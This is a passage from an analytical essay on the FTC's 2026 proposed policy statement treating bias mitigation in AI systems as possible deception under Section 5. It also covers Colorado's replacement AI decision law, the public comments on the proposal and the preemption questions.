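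The order also groups "differential treatment" with "impact", though people disagree much more about the second. Differential treatment means that the algorithm uses a person's race, or that someone intends it to sort people by race. Differential impact means that a rule that ignores race excludes more members of one group. According to Edenberg and Wood, American law counts such an effect as discrimination only if it has no business justification. The bank could therefore defend itself by showing that its algorithm predicts repayment, but a firm could not defend a hiring test that has nothing to do with the job. In these two cases, the law is close to the public-justification paper's view, even though its argument was meant to satisfy libertarians.

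### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC missed the order's deadline by almost four months. On July 1, 2026, its two commissioners voted to publish the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and invited comments until the end of that month. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 law with a narrower one, which Tech Policy Press discusses in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The new law uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for bias in hiring, housing, lending and similar decisions.

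The FTC bases its reasoning on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Companies lead customers to expect that an AI system will be accurate and suited to its task, so a company that secretly steers the system towards an ideological objective may deceive them. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints a passage that applies this reasoning even when the company steers the system to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's "recently revised" act as an example. The company may avoid the charge by clearly disclosing that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

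When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) asserted that Colorado's act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to "comply with and advance the state's ideological objectives". It also argued that federal law preempts, or overrides, such a law to the extent that the two conflict. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that the proposal could put a company in breach of Section 5 for training a chatbot to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

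Everyone should be able to accept part of this theory. A company that sells a research assistant as impartial and secretly trains it to promote a party is misleading people, whichever party it is. But the FTC also has to show that obeying an anti-discrimination law goes against what customers expect. An employer who buys software to screen applicants presumably expects it to be lawful, and would be angry to discover that it marked down applicants with Black-coded names. Colorado's law is meant to protect the applicants, who aren't the customers, so a theory based on what the customer was promised leaves them out.

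The proposal also needs some idea of what a model would have produced before the company altered it. The law firm ZwillGen objects in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. This is a serious problem for the theory because developers shape every assistant's answers after pre-training, so there is no truthful original they could have left alone. If the FTC treats the version without anti-discrimination training as the natural one, it builds whatever prejudices the training text contained into the standard, and the objection that neutrality favours existing arrangements fully applies.

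### What the comments objected to

The ACLU, the R Street Institute and many other organisations filed comments on the FTC's proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups urged the FTC to withdraw it. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address discrimination makes a system less accurate, and pointed to more than a decade of research on evaluating AI systems. Reducing bias can indeed improve accuracy, as with the translation program that turned John's brother into a woman. But Edenberg and Wood, who are not hostile to civil rights law, cite evidence that meeting even one fairness measure can reduce accuracy considerably. Whether it does in a given system is an epistemic question that a test can answer,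 and neither side can settle it for every system in advance.

In a comment from state attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) stressed that people also use predictive models, computer vision and AI agents, and that any policy must be based on an accurate understanding of how AI works. This matters especially for Colorado. A user can ask a chatbot for one side of an argument and judge whether the answer provides it, but a person rejected through a scoring program made no request and usually never sees the score.

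Some of the opposition came from groups with little interest in expanding civil rights law. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also called for withdrawal because it thought the policy raised free-speech problems and would discourage innovation. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argued that the FTC was condemning the states for dictating what AI systems produce while claiming the same power for itself. She warned that the precedent "will be inherited by every administration that follows".

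Her point is also the best test of whether the proposal could satisfy both sides. Suppose a later administration decided that a "colour-blind" hiring model pursued an ideological objective because it ignored the effects of past discrimination, and threatened its developer with action under Section 5. Supporters of the FTC's proposal would surely object that the government was punishing a view about fairness. They would be right, and the same objection applies when the proposal treats a state's view about fairness as ideology. A rule against deceiving customers can survive a change of government because, unlike a rule against ideological objectives, it doesn't depend on who decides which objectives are ideological.

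The FTC's leadership does have a principled view about disparate impact. In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue claims based on unequal effects alone. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called such claims "nearly impossible to square with our colorblind Constitution". He argued that they punish businesses without evidence that anyone intended to discriminate, and so push them to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. Researchers could study whether businesses respond this way, but whether a harmful rule can be wrongful without bad intent is a question of values. The public-justification paper disagrees with Ferguson on that question, though it is sympathetic to libertarians. Ferguson is entitled to his view, but it doesn't follow that the opposing view is ideological bias, or that Colorado is pursuing an ideology when it asks companies to obey existing civil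 rights laws.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

The FTC had apparently not adopted a final version of its statement by early December 2026. Even if it adopts one, a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in its comment that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act, which a conflict between the two would require. It adds that courts are unlikely to give much weight to agency guidance of this kind.

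Colorado's original law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. News coverage reposted by Currier (2026) described the department's move as the federal government's first attempt to intervene in a suit against a state AI law. The replacement law dates from May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), and companies must comply from January 1, 2027.

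The new law mostly requires disclosure. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that it covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care, insurance and essential government services. A company must give notice that it uses such a system. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company must describe the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights, which include asking how to correct inaccurate data. People can't demand corrections to opinions, predictions or scores. Giving someone a notice does not seem to require a company to falsify any truthful output.

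The state attorney general published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, but had apparently not adopted final rules by early December. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw complained that this would not bind the office later. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. But that suit challenged the old law, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the deadline for the new law.
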